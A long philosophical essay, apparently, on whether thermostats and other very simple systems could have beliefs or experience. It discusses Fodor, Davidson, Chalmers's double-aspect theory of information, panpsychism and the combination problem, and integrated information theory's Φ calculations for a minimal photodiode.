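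Aguilera Dreyse objects that a vending machine also passes Fodor's test. He imagines one that contains a small computer and sells drinks for a pound. It responds correctly to all 4,563 ways of making a pound from British coins worth between a penny and a pound. If someone inserts more, it subtracts a pound from the total and returns the difference. No law of nature concerns being worth a pound, so by Fodor's test the machine is a candidate for having mental representations, which Aguilera Dreyse considers absurd. He adds that a creature could perceive only natural kinds, such as trees and horses, and still have mental representations. Fodor later agreed that what matters is whether a system makes inferences, not whether the properties it detects figure in laws of nature.

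A defender of proto-belief can accept the vending machine as another simple believer. She can also reply that Fodor's test concerns what a system can detect, so a thermostat might fail it and still have a belief about the one thing it does detect. Fodor would have rejected this. In a 1987 note, he allowed that the curve of a thermostat's metal strip might represent the temperature, but said that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs and desires would refute itself. He was stating a conviction, much as Searle did, and gave the defender no new reason to change her mind.

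### Thoughts with parts that recombine

Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that thought must meet a requirement he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is happy must also be able to think that Anna is happy and that Ben is tall. Thinking that Anna is tall involves two abilities, thinking about Anna and thinking of something as tall, and each can be used in other thoughts. A person who can think about ten subjects and ten properties in this way can combine them into a hundred different thoughts.

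The thermostat appears to meet this requirement only because of how McCarthy describes it. He says it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, which covers every combination of the one subject, the room, with the three predicates. But nothing in the thermostat corresponds to "room" separately from "too cold", because its state has no parts that could appear in another state. McCarthy accepted this when he said that the structure of the sentence belongs to our language.

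Honeybees are a harder case. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, quotes Peter Carruthers's example of a bee that thinks there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. Carruthers believes that this thought contains separate concepts of nectar, distance, direction and hive. A bee can combine many distances with many directions, but it is much less clear that it could think that the hive is north of the nectar, or use its concept of distance for anything except finding its way. Carruthers replies that a concept need only combine with some others, not all.

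His weaker requirement is plausible for bees, but some heating systems also meet it. Suppose a controller has one memory register for the room (bedroom, kitchen or hall) and another for its condition (too cold, OK or too hot). It can represent nine situations by combining six values. A defender of proto-belief can therefore argue that recombination comes in degrees and that this controller has a low degree of it. This is a good defense of the controller, but it doesn't help the ordinary thermostat, whose states don't recombine at all.

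### Connections with other beliefs

A third proposal is that a belief must be able to combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. In 1978, Stephen Stich used this idea to distinguish beliefs from other states that carry information in the mind. English speakers follow rules of grammar that most of them couldn't state. Whatever stores those rules affects how they speak, but they can't use it to reason about other things, so Stich denied that it is a belief.

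He later gave the example of an old woman he called Mrs T, who as a young woman had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but her memory had become so poor that she didn't know whether he was dead, or even what an assassination was. Most people hesitate to say that she still believed McKinley was assassinated.

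Donald Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that beliefs always come in large networks. He used Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up a tree after the cat has slipped away. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree. Davidson asked how the dog could believe this without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn. There is no fixed list of beliefs the dog must have, but if it had none of them, he saw no reason to say that its belief was about a tree.

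Bees have at least the beginnings of such a network, which the thermostat lacks. Bumblebees that had learned to tell cubes from spheres by touch in the dark could later tell them apart by sight, so what they learned through one sense was available to another. This is a long way from human reasoning, but more connections could be added to this one.

Mrs T's case seems to support the continuity argument, because she gradually lost the connections between her belief about McKinley and her other beliefs, and no single loss ended it. But if Stich is right that she no longer had the belief by the end, a belief can disappear gradually. A defender of the argument has to say that she still had a minimal belief about McKinley. That is possible, since she could still answer a question about him, but it is then unclear how her belief differs from her memory of a sentence.

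The defender can also point out that the thermostat's state is connected with its goal. Someone who wants a warm room and believes it is cold has a reason to turn on the heat, and the thermostat turns on the heat too. But a person with the same belief and a different desire might instead open a window to keep milk cold. The thermostat's state always has the same effect on the furnace, so there is no need to suppose that a separate belief and desire combine to produce that effect.

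### Understanding that one could be wrong

Davidson argued for a stronger requirement in *Thought and Talk* (1975), that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be false, which requires the concept of belief. In 1982 he illustrated this with surprise. If you believe you have a coin in your pocket and then find none, your surprise involves a second belief, that your earlier belief was false. Davidson thought a creature could come to understand the difference between how things seem and how they are only by communicating with others in a language.

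Whether a thermostat's state can be mistaken is a separate question from whether the thermostat can recognize a mistake. When a child takes a candle away from the coil, the thermostat changes its state, but it doesn't register that its previous state was an error. A bee that finds no food where it expected some will search nearby, which is a sensible way to deal with an error, but Davidson would say this doesn't show that the bee understands it was wrong. Adults have this understanding, while babies probably don't.

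Babies are the main difficulty for Davidson, because many people are confident that a one-year-old who reaches behind a cushion for a toy believes the toy is there. Being wrong is also different from knowing that one can be wrong, so a critic can say that Davidson has described beliefs about beliefs rather than belief itself. Andrews and Radenovic argue that there is little reason to think belief requires language. If they are right, Davidson's requirement excludes too much to show where belief begins. But rejecting it doesn't show that thermostats have beliefs.

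### Complexity and organisation

A determined defender can describe every one of these differences as a difference in complexity, but whether that is fair depends on what "complexity" means. If it means having many parts or doing many things, complexity doesn't produce belief by itself. Aguilera Dreyse gives the example of the nervous system in the wall of the human gut, which has about a hundred million neurons, combines signals from the brain with information about the intestine, and coordinates elaborate patterns of movement. Hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs. McCarthy also said that belief is not primarily a matter of complexity.

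People do differ from thermostats in complexity if "complexity" includes how the parts work together, but then the word "only" is misleading. The same stones can make a pile or an arch, and an arch is not just a more complex pile. The ability to recombine parts of a thought, or to use one belief for many purposes, seems to be a similar difference in organization. It can develop gradually and still be absent from the simplest systems. Defenders of the continuity argument would have to show that these abilities are just more of something the thermostat already has, and so far they have mostly shown that the abilities come in degrees.

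### Between believing and not believing

Several philosophers accept unclear or minimal cases of belief without accepting the continuity argument. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares having a belief to having a personality trait. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge tends to look there when she wants a beer, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that the fridge is not empty. Such dispositions to act, have experiences and draw conclusions make up a stereotype of the belief. She has the belief if she matches the stereotype well enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

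Schwitzgebel's dispositional account allows for cases between believing and not believing. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't realise that Budweiser is a beer. If asked whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, Schwitzgebel would describe which dispositions Joe has and not insist on a yes or no.

The thermostat has only one of the dispositions that go with believing that a room is too cold. This arguably makes it a very slight match for the stereotype of that belief, but matching a stereotype slightly is different from having a slight amount of the thing. A striped sofa matches part of the stereotype of a tiger without being slightly a tiger. Joe is a real borderline case because he has many of the relevant dispositions and lacks others.

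Hutto instead argues that Malcolm's dog has a belief without content. If the belief could be true or false, there should be an answer to what exactly the dog believes. It might believe that a cat is in the tree, or only that something worth chasing is up there, and nothing in its behaviour seems to decide between these. Some philosophers conclude that the dog has no beliefs, but Hutto thinks its belief is an attitude that is directed at a situation and guides what the dog does, without representing the situation in a way that could be true or false. He thinks that people have such attitudes too, and that beliefs with content depend on language.

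One could try to extend Hutto's proposal to thermostats. A thermostat's state would then have no content, so there would be no need to choose between a belief about the room and a belief about the sensor. But a thermostat on a cold windowsill could no longer have a false belief, and that possibility was much of what made McCarthy's description attractive. Hutto's proposal also isn't a version of the proto-belief claim. It puts the simplest beliefs and the beliefs people express in sentences in one broad class, but adding complexity to the first doesn't by itself produce the second.

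*The Lower Bounds of Belief* comes closest to combining a gradual border with a real difference in kind. It treats belief as a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not people have a word for it. An animal with beliefs should have some representations structured like language, and should form, store and update them roughly as people do. The border is fuzzy because a species may have some of these features without the others.

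The second criterion leads to testable predictions. For example, people often value something more because they worked hard for it, and think less of an option after rejecting it. The abstract reports that researchers have observed both effects in several other species, and cites this as evidence that these animals update their beliefs as we do. The theory starts from human psychology because human belief is the example we understand best. This may be unfair to creatures whose minds work differently, but evidence from other species may later change our conception of the kind. The abstract only outlines the theory, but it explains how there could be real uncertainty about bees and none about thermostats, which have neither a language-like structure nor a stock of representations to update.

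Researchers have begun to apply similar criteria to large language models, which are programs trained to predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, fits with the model's other such states, works the same way across different subjects, and affects what the model does. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), examined methods for detecting from a model's internal activity whether it takes a sentence to be true. Methods that worked on ordinary statements often failed when the researchers added "not", which suggests that they had not found anything that behaves like belief. These results cover only older models and particular methods, so they don't show that language models have no beliefs. Anyone can find a thermostat's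 state by opening the case, but the states that might be beliefs are hard to find in a language model, even though it can produce an enormous variety of connected sentences.

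## Chalmers's argument that a thermostat might have experience

A thermostat might have experiences even if it has no beliefs, because an experience need not be about anything or play any part in reasoning. David Chalmers has given the best-known defence of this possibility. He discusses it, for example, in a reply to the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had proposed a machine slightly more complicated than a thermostat as a model of consciousness.

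### From a small network to a thermostat

Lloyd wanted to find the simplest information processing that could underlie conscious experience. He chose connectionist networks, in which simple units pass signals to one another somewhat as nerve cells do, and in particular NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. In such a network, many units together represent each thing, and one pattern of activity can carry several pieces of information at once. Lloyd compared this superposition to ordinary experience, in which someone looking at a Tudor cottage takes in many aspects of it together. He also required a system to make distinctions like those people make, which NETtalk does by distinguishing the sounds of English.

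In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asks why Lloyd stopped at a network. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. One can interpret it as representing the temperature, and it distinguishes hot from cold, as people do. It has no superposition, but Chalmers thinks a two-unit network, which he calls a "superthermostat", could have it. He also doubts that experience needs superposition. He imagines a traumatised creature that can no longer notice any difference except between hot and cold, and says it would still have experiences.

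Chalmers is partly teasing Lloyd. He says that either Lloyd's reasoning contains a deep insight or something has gone terribly wrong, and he thinks there is some truth in both.

Chalmers thinks the network explains nothing about experience. Lloyd concedes that NETtalk has no experience and is only a model of it. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that NETtalk models experience than that it *has* experience, because a model should explain the thing it models. Studying NETtalk may explain how a system tells sounds apart and uses the differences, but not why experience should accompany this processing. A theorist can assume that the structure of experience matches the structure of the processing and work out one from the other, but a theory of experience should explain why they match. Chalmers thinks adding more units would not solve the problem. So even if thermostats have experiences,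 studying how they work will not explain why anything has them.

### Requirements that seem too strong

Chalmers argues that it is surprisingly hard to name a kind of processing that experience requires and very simple systems lack. One traditional candidate is the ability to report an experience, but he rejects it because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they can't report.

A weaker candidate is introspection, since perhaps a state is an experience only if the system thinks about that state, or at least could. Lloyd objected that this leads to an infinite regress, with each thought needing another thought about it. Chalmers answers that the regress stops if the thought about the state can be unconscious. He objects instead that people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences, and that a dog might see things without having a concept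 of seeing. He accepts that the issue is complicated, and philosophers who tie consciousness to thoughts about one's own states would dispute both examples.

Chalmers also considers whether experience requires complexity. Life requires complexity, but only because adaptation and reproduction do. If experience requires it too, the reason must likewise be that complexity makes possible some further function that experience depends on, and that function is hard to identify.

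Chalmers considers the processes that give rise to experience in people, such as those behind colour vision. It seems essential to him that they discriminate between things and make the results available to the overall system for controlling behaviour. A thermostat discriminates between cold and warm and uses the difference to control a furnace. He concludes it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

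This would be a very weak proof, because experience may have a requirement that nobody has thought of. A doctor in 1850 could have shown that bad smells, damp and cold are each unnecessary for cholera, but that would not have shown that cholera needs no particular cause. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers does not claim to have proved anything. He says that anyone who calls a conscious thermostat crazy should explain why, and that he can see no missing ingredient that experience *obviously* requires. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the idea without argument, but it does not rule out a requirement that isn't obvious.

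It is also doubtful that the thermostat has both of the features Chalmers picks out. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he says that consciousness in familiar cases goes with information that is directly available for "global control", meaning widespread use in guiding behaviour. For example, a woman who sees a red light can stop, mention it, remember it or wonder whether it is broken. A thermostat can use its information to control only one thing. The information reaches every part of the system that could use it, but only because there is just one such part. If global control means having many possible uses for the same information, a thermostat doesn't have even a simple form of it.

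### Information with two aspects

Chalmers also proposes a theory, the double-aspect theory of information, on which a thermostat might have experience. He takes his notion of information from Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication. For Shannon, a state carries information because it is one of several possible states, regardless of what it is about. Chalmers calls a set of possible states, together with the differences between them, an information space.

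Chalmers uses the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's phrase "a difference that makes a difference" to find such a space in a physical object. A light switch has endlessly many positions, but the light stays on until the switch is about a third of the way down, and is off below that. The switch therefore counts as having two states, one for each effect on the light. A dimmer has a continuous range of states, because each small turn changes the brightness. A state in a space of *n* states carries log₂ *n* bits, which gives one bit for the ordinary switch and about 1.6 bits for a device with three states.

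Experiences form information spaces too. Colours, for instance, differ in hue, saturation and brightness, so the space of colour experiences has three dimensions. The visual system also analyses light along three axes. Chalmers finds the same abstract space in the brain's processing and in experience, and suggests that this is no coincidence. According to his double-aspect principle, information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He offers this as a candidate for a basic law of nature alongside the laws of physics, because he thinks that no physical description of a system could entail that it has experience.

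This kind of information isn't about anything, so Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on whether a thermostat's state is about the room, its own sensor or nothing at all. He can accept everything Searle and Dretske say about borrowed meaning and still ask whether the thermostat feels anything.

Chalmers supports the principle mostly with arguments about people. In one thought experiment, someone gradually replaces your brain cells with silicon chips that do exactly the same jobs. If your experience faded, you would still sincerely judge that colours looked as vivid as ever, because your judgements depend on jobs that the chips still do. You would be fully rational and yet hugely mistaken about your own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that any system with the same detailed organisation as yours would also be conscious, whatever its material. He uses a second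 thought experiment to argue that its experiences would be the same as yours. Someone installs a switch that alternates between a group of your brain cells and matching chips. If the two gave different experiences, flipping the switch might change your experience of red to blue, and you could not notice. Information is a simple feature of a system's organisation, so it is the right sort of thing to appear in a basic law.

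If he is right, being made of metal doesn't rule out a thermostat's having experience. But both thought experiments start with a person and keep the person's organisation throughout. A thermostat has nothing like that organisation, so the argument removes one objection to the claim that thermostats have experience but gives no reason to believe it.

Chalmers also tries to explain why people find experience mysterious. The later stages of colour vision receive a colour's position in the three-dimensional space, but no information about the wavelengths of the light or the firing of the nerve cells. When someone asks such a system how red differs from green, it can only answer that they are just different. It would naturally come to describe colours as qualities that it knows directly and cannot put into words. Chalmers suggests that since information states would explain why we make such judgements,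 they may also be responsible for experience. This reasoning led him to the theory. But a thermostat makes no judgements about its states, so there are none to explain in its case.

### What the three states would be like

Chalmers's thermostat can heat, cool or do nothing. If all information has an experiential aspect, each of these three states comes with an experience, and the experience changes whenever the state does.

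Chalmers roughly pictures the thermostat's experience as a visual field that is entirely black, entirely white or entirely grey, but says that this is much too rich. A visual field has height and width, and even plain black has a character that a thermostat's state would lack. Grey also lies between black and white, whereas the thermostat's three experiences need only differ from one another. He doubts that anything in human experience resembles them, and thinks we probably can't imagine them, just as a blind person can't imagine sight.

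Chalmers says the thermostat would have no concepts, thoughts, intelligence or self-awareness, only something like an unarticulated "flash" of experience. There is also no reason to suppose that the state that starts the heating would feel like cold. The double-aspect principle determines how many experiences there are and how they differ, but Chalmers leaves open why an information space should have one experiential character and not another. The thermostat also would not notice the rhythm of the heating going on and off, because that would take memory, as the neuroscientist Romain Brette points out in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*

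Chalmers also hesitates to say that the thermostat itself has these experiences. We normally say that a woman has experiences, not that her brain does, though they depend on her brain in some way. Likewise, he thinks it is more accurate to say that certain experiences are associated with the thermostat, and he thinks we should not expect to find a subject inside it.

A rock raises this problem more sharply because it expands and contracts with the temperature, and so contains information too. If the principle is unrestricted, there would be experience wherever one thing affects another. Chalmers would still not quite call the rock conscious, because we pick it out as an object rather than as something that processes information. It contains many small systems, but their experiences do not belong to the rock any more than his own belong to his office. He says a thermostat has a "canonical"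 information space, so it makes more sense to speak of the thermostat's experiences.

### How far down experience goes

Another of Chalmers's arguments starts with people and moves down a scale of complexity. He sees little reason to doubt that dogs and mice have experiences, once we separate experience from having a sense of self. A mouse can see many differences between things, and he thinks it natural to suppose that it experiences them. He applies the same reasoning to lizards, fish and slugs.

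Chalmers expects experience to become simpler as perception does, until it is as simple as it can be. He finds it unlikely that a fairly rich experience would vanish all at once between one animal and the next, or that experience would dwindle faster than perception, leaving some animals that perceive a lot but experience very little. One of these would have to happen if experience stopped among animals that still perceive a good deal. He thinks the most natural place for the simplest experience is a system that makes one or two distinctions and acts on them.

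This resembles the continuity argument for proto-belief, but it is harder to answer by appealing to vagueness. There may be no exact point at which a creature starts to have beliefs, just as there is no exact number of hairs that makes a man bald. Chalmers thinks it is much less plausible that there could be no fact about whether a system has any experience. If there is always a fact, experience has to begin at a definite level of complexity, and it seems odd that a system of *n* parts should have none while one of *n* + 1 parts has some. A theory on which even the simplest systems have experience needs no such threshold. He adds that if experience is a fundamental property, as mass is, we should expect to find it throughout the universe and not just in a few complicated systems that appeared late in its history.

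The argument is fairly persuasive for mice and fish, but it becomes weaker towards the bottom of the scale. If experience shrinks gradually until hardly any is left, losing the last of it is a small change, which could happen well above the level of a thermostat. No animal would have to lose a rich experience suddenly or perceive much more than it experiences. Any particular cut-off still looks arbitrary, but that may only reflect our ignorance. The boiling point of a liquid also looks arbitrary until someone explains it by the forces between molecules. The comparison with mass will appeal only to people who already agree that experience is fundamental.

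Chalmers mentions that simple systems might have only the ingredients of experience that panprotopsychism describes, which would weaken his case. Experience could then begin gradually, and a thermostat would have the ingredients without any experience.

Chalmers was very tentative about the whole view. In 1995 he called the double-aspect principle "extremely speculative" and more of an idea than a theory. A year later he wrote that the key to a fundamental theory more likely than not lay elsewhere. He was much more confident of his dualism, the view that experience is not physical but depends on physical processes by natural law, than of anything resembling panpsychism. He also considered restricting the principle, for example to information that a system amplifies until it has large effects, or to particular kinds of causation. His hunch was that there may well be some such restriction,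 but that a thermostat might still meet it. Wilson (2018) reports in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* that Chalmers had by then expressed a preference for idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, over panpsychism.

### Experience in the metal

On the double-aspect principle, a thermostat has experience because of what it does. Another argument for experience in simple machines starts from the matter they are made of. Turausky traces it to Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who noticed that physics describes matter only by its structure and effects. A physicist can say how an electron's charge affects other charges, but not what the electron is like in itself. The only matter each of us knows in another way is our own brain, where we find experience. Eddington inferred that the inner nature of other matter is probably continuous with that experience,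 though he did not think all matter has the more specialised features of consciousness.

Galen Strawson combines this idea with his argument that experience could not emerge from wholly unexperiencing stuff, and concludes that matter's smallest parts have some form of experience. On this argument, a thermostat's metal coil would contain just as much experience if someone melted it into a lump, and the thermostat need not have an experience of its own, any more than a crowd does. Wilson notes that Strawson, one of the most influential panpsychists, rules out consciousness in everyday inanimate objects, which would include thermostats.

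Chalmers's later work on panpsychism also attributes experience to matter's smallest parts, such as the quarks and photons he uses as examples in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) presents panpsychism as a way to reconcile the best argument for dualism with the best argument for materialism. Dualists argue that we can conceive of a world physically like ours but without experience, and materialists argue that physical events have only physical causes. If experience is the inner nature of physical things, they can both be right, because the physical description leaves experience out even though experience does the causing. Panprotopsychism would also reconcile the two arguments, but neither view gives any reason to single out thermostats.

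In 1996, Chalmers tried to join the two routes. Physics treats properties such as mass and charge as mere positions in information spaces, and he suggested that experience might be what fills those positions. In his slogan, "Experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside." He saw that this creates a difficulty for anything larger than a particle. Each of a thermostat's three states is a pattern in a vast number of atoms. If the atoms already have an inner nature, so does the pattern, and a separate experience for the whole thermostat looks redundant.

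One possible solution is that the atoms' experiences combine in a way that matches the information they jointly carry, so that many tiny experiences would make up one experience with three possible states. Chalmers also considered an additional law of nature that produces an experience whenever a group of atoms carries the right kind of information. Such a law would solve the problem, but the theory would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

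### The combination problem

It is harder to explain how experiences combine than how bricks do. William James argued that a hundred feelings, packed together as closely as possible, would each remain the same separate feeling. If a hundred-and-first feeling appeared that belonged to the whole group, it would be something new, and the original hundred would not explain it. Philip Goff, who quotes James, thinks the central difficulty is explaining how many subjects, the beings who have the experiences, could add up to one more.

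The problem is serious for panpsychists because they criticise materialists for failing to explain how experience arises from matter that has none. Roelofs (2020) says that panpsychist explanations of human consciousness in terms of tiny consciousnesses therefore have to do better than physical explanations. Critics reply that getting one complex mind from many simple ones is just as difficult as getting a mind from mindless things.

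If panpsychism is true, something like combination must happen in people, because each person has a single complex experience. There is no such evidence about a thermostat. A principle that explained how experiences combine in a brain would also determine whether a thermostat is a subject. If any causal connection is enough, the coil probably has an experience of its own, but so does a stone. If combination requires the kind of integration that brains have, the coil is only a collection of separate experiences. Until someone finds the principle, panpsychism gives little support to the claim that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

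Coleman's *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* defends panqualityism, a form of panprotopsychism. On this view, basic matter has qualities like those we meet in experience but contains no subjects to experience them, so small subjects don't have to combine into larger ones. Panqualityists still have to explain how arranging matter in a certain way produces a subject that is aware of its qualities. If a thermostat's arrangement is too simple for that, neither the thermostat nor its atoms have experience.

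The double-aspect principle by itself avoids the worst of this problem, because experience that comes directly from a system's information doesn't have to be a sum of smaller experiences. But the principle creates another problem, since a nerve cell handles information as a thermostat does, and so do many groups of cells whose work we call unconscious. Chalmers accepts that, without some restriction, there would be experience in all of these, though it would not be *yours*. Your head would contain many other subjects, some very similar to you, which he finds stranger than a conscious thermostat.

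### Brains and living things

Searle (1997) reviewed *The Conscious Mind* for the *New York Review of Books* in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*. He found some of Chalmers's claims absurd and thought Chalmers had denied several obvious truths. Two months later the magazine printed an exchange between them, *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997). Chalmers answered that appeals to the obvious settle nothing here, since people disagree about what is obvious and what is absurd. In a further reply on his website, he complained that Searle was still offering "unargued gut reactions".

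Searle and Chalmers disagreed about how much follows from the fact that brains cause consciousness. Searle held that anything else would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's to be conscious. At the end of his letter, Chalmers objected that this only states the problem, leaving open why the brain causes consciousness, which of its properties matter and what laws are involved. If the relevant property turned out to be information processing, a thermostat might have a little consciousness.

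Chalmers is right that Searle has not explained consciousness, but people can know what causes something before they know how. They used willow bark against pain long before chemists could explain why it worked, and its success gave them no reason to think gravel would relieve pain too. Chalmers also argues that brains and thermostats are in the same position, because a complete account of how either works would not need to mention consciousness. This leaves out other evidence about brains. Each of us has experiences, and we know that anaesthetics and head injuries affect them. Nobody has comparable evidence about thermostats, which is a good reason not to believe that they have experiences. It is not much of a reason to believe that they have none, since it is unclear what evidence anyone could have collected.

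Wilson takes up Chalmers's challenge to say why a conscious thermostat is a crazy idea. She says that if her behaviour were no more flexible than a thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious, as we conclude of a corpse. She thinks consciousness is an adaptation that helps animals move about and protect themselves. Some stroke patients, for example, ignore everything on their left, and may leave half their food or fail to notice an approaching car. Corals probably feel no pain, because they are fixed to the sea floor and could not get away from whatever hurt them, and pain would be even less useful to a thermostat.

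Wilson answers Chalmers with cases we know something about, but she sees a gap in her own argument. Weight is useful to animals because it keeps them from flying off the earth, yet natural selection did not create weight, and everything with mass has it. Selection only gave elephants and mice weights that suit their ways of life. Chalmers could say that selection likewise shaped the rich experience of animals from something that was already everywhere. Wilson's account makes experience in thermostats unlikely, but rules it out only if experience, unlike weight, originated through natural selection.

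### Which information belongs to the thermostat

Brette agrees with Chalmers that nobody should reject a theory just because it implies that surprising things are conscious. But he criticizes Chalmers for putting brains and thermostats on a single scale of information processing. One of his objections uses the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes until she twitches it again. They notice nothing, and Brette thinks they clearly have no experiences while frozen. He infers that a thing in a fixed state can't experience anything either, and a thermostat may stay in one state for hours.

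Chalmers had already wondered whether a thermostat would have experience only while it was changing. If Brette is right, it could have at most a brief experience each time it switched. However, a thermostat is not exactly like the frozen people, in whom everything has stopped. Between switches, its information state stays the same, but its coil still winds and unwinds slightly.

Brette also argues that only an outside observer can connect the thermostat's state with temperature. If someone replaced the sensor with a random number generator, he says, the rest of the thermostat would work exactly as before, so it cannot be conscious of temperature. A reader of his post replied that an electric current in the visual cortex can make a person see a flash of light when there is no light, and that this is still an experience. The reader is right. Brette's point is a reason to doubt that a thermostat's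 experience would have content, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to have content.

Brette makes a stronger objection when he asks what makes something a subject. Chalmers defines an information space by a causal pathway and its possible effects, so the space depends on which pathway we choose. Suppose the coil of a household thermostat opens and closes the contacts and also moves a pointer along a scale. The pathway from the coil to the furnace gives a space of two states, while the pathway to the pointer gives a continuous range. The same coil might then have an experience that jumps between two values, one that varies smoothly, or both. Chalmers admits that slightly different ways of dividing up causes and effects usually yield slightly different information spaces, and he has no rule for choosing among them.

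Calling one information space canonical does not help. The furnace's two states seem canonical because people buy thermostats to control furnaces, but someone who only wanted a thermometer could say the same of the pointer's range. Human purposes may determine what a thermostat's state means, but not what it feels like, if it feels like anything. Chalmers would need a restriction, based on the system's own physical workings, that picks out the right information. Integrated information theory attempts to provide one, though Brette thinks it also fails to define a subject sensibly.

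## What theories of consciousness say about very small systems

Chalmers had no rule for deciding which of a thermostat's many information states, if any, belong to a subject. Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) claim to have a rule that determines, from a system's physical workings, whether it has experience, how much it has and which parts belong to the subject. *An information integration theory of consciousness*, by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi (2004), begins with two features of human experience. Each experience differs from a vast number of others the person could have had, and each is a unity. The paper proposes that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, and it measures this capacity by a quantity called Φ (phi).

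Integrated information theory's standard example is a photodiode, an electronic component that responds to light. *Qualia*, a 2009 paper, describes a person and a photodiode facing a screen that is sometimes lit and sometimes dark. The photodiode distinguishes two possibilities, so it generates one bit of information. The person who sees a lit screen generates far more, because her brain also rules out a blue screen, a chequered screen and every frame of every film. The theory holds that consciousness also requires this information to be integrated. A camera chip with a million photodiodes can be in 2^1,000,000 different states, but no photodiode affects any other. Cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change what each piece does, so the chip as a whole integrates no information.

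Tononi and his collaborator Christof Koch wrote that, strictly speaking, even a photodiode with only two states is not completely unconscious. Searle objected in the *New York Review of Books* that the information in an unconscious device exists only relative to someone who interprets it. Koch and Tononi replied that they had always agreed with this. The information they measure consists of the differences a system makes to itself, whether or not anyone observes it.

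### How to calculate Φ

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) sets out a version of the theory that is exact enough to apply to small circuits. The calculation starts with a set of units, such as nerve cells or logic gates, and treats everything outside the set as fixed. The remaining steps, slightly simplified, are as follows.

1. For each unit and each group of units, work out what its present state implies about the set's previous state and its next state. Only units and groups with both causes and effects inside the set count.
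2. Divide the set into two parts and replace the signals from one part to the other with random noise. Measure how much this changes the results of step 1.
3. Do the same for every other possible cut. Φ is the size of the change from the cut that makes the least difference.
4. Repeat the calculation for every other set of units. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts as a conscious system, or "complex".

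Step 3 is included because experience is unified. If a set consists of two halves that hardly affect each other, cutting between them makes little difference, so Φ is low however active each half is. Step 4 determines where one subject ends and another begins. Oizumi and colleagues identify the complex's experience with its whole structure of causes and effects, and the amount of experience with Φ.

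The smallest conscious system in "From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness: Integrated Information Theory 3.0" is a photodiode with a memory. It has two units, a detector D and a predictor P. D receives two signals from outside and one from P, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. P turns on one step after D does and sends a signal back, so D then needs only one outside signal to turn on again.

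Suppose that exactly one of the outside signals is on. D will then turn on if P is on and stay off if P is off, so each unit simply copies the other. If D is on now, P must have been on a moment ago and will be on a moment from now. Without this information, the chance that P was on would be one half, so D's state shifts that probability by 0.5 for the past and by 0.5 for the future. P's state does the same for D. Replacing either connection with noise leaves one unit without an effect in the system and the other without a cause, so both drop out of the calculation. In this version of the theory, each unit's contribution is its shift of 0.5 + 0.5, weighted by how irreducible that contribution is, which is also 0.5. The result is

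Φ = 2 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1,

which is the value that Oizumi and colleagues published. They conclude that this photodiode is conscious, though only minimally.

A photodiode without the connection back to D has a Φ of zero, because neither of its units has both a cause and an effect within the system. Nothing inside the photodiode affects its detector, and its output affects nothing inside it. Φ is also zero for any feed-forward circuit, in which signals travel in only one direction, however large and complicated the circuit is.

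Oizumi and colleagues point out that the minimal photodiode would have exactly the same experience as a temperature sensor with the same two-unit mechanism, so its experience would not be of light. They roughly describe the experience as "it is like this rather than not like this". It would also be the same whether the units were on or off, because the pattern of causes and effects is symmetrical. IIT differs in this from Chalmers's double-aspect principle, on which a thermostat's experience changes whenever its information state does. More strangely, the rules seem to imply that the photodiode would have its experience only in intermediate light, when exactly one of the two outside signals is on. The loop is broken if both are on, because D then turns on whatever P does, and also if both are off, because D then stays off.

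An ordinary household thermostat is harder to classify. The small magnet makes the contacts' present position affect their next one, and the furnace affects the coil by warming the room. Without this feedback, the device would be feed-forward and, under IIT, have no experience. Applying IIT would require calculating Φ for the contacts and magnet, for the whole thermostat and for the heated house. Because these candidates overlap, only the one with the highest Φ would count, so the house might have an experience while the thermostat has none.

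### Why a computer could have less experience than a photodiode

Two systems can behave identically and still differ in Φ. Oizumi and colleagues built a small network with feedback in which Φ was 0.76. They then "unfolded" it into a much larger feed-forward network, which used long chains of units to carry forward what the original had remembered through its loops. The two networks gave the same outputs for every possible series of inputs over at least four steps, but the unfolded one had a Φ of zero. (The network with feedback was far more elaborate than the photodiode, yet its Φ was lower. Size and sophistication do not guarantee a higher value.)

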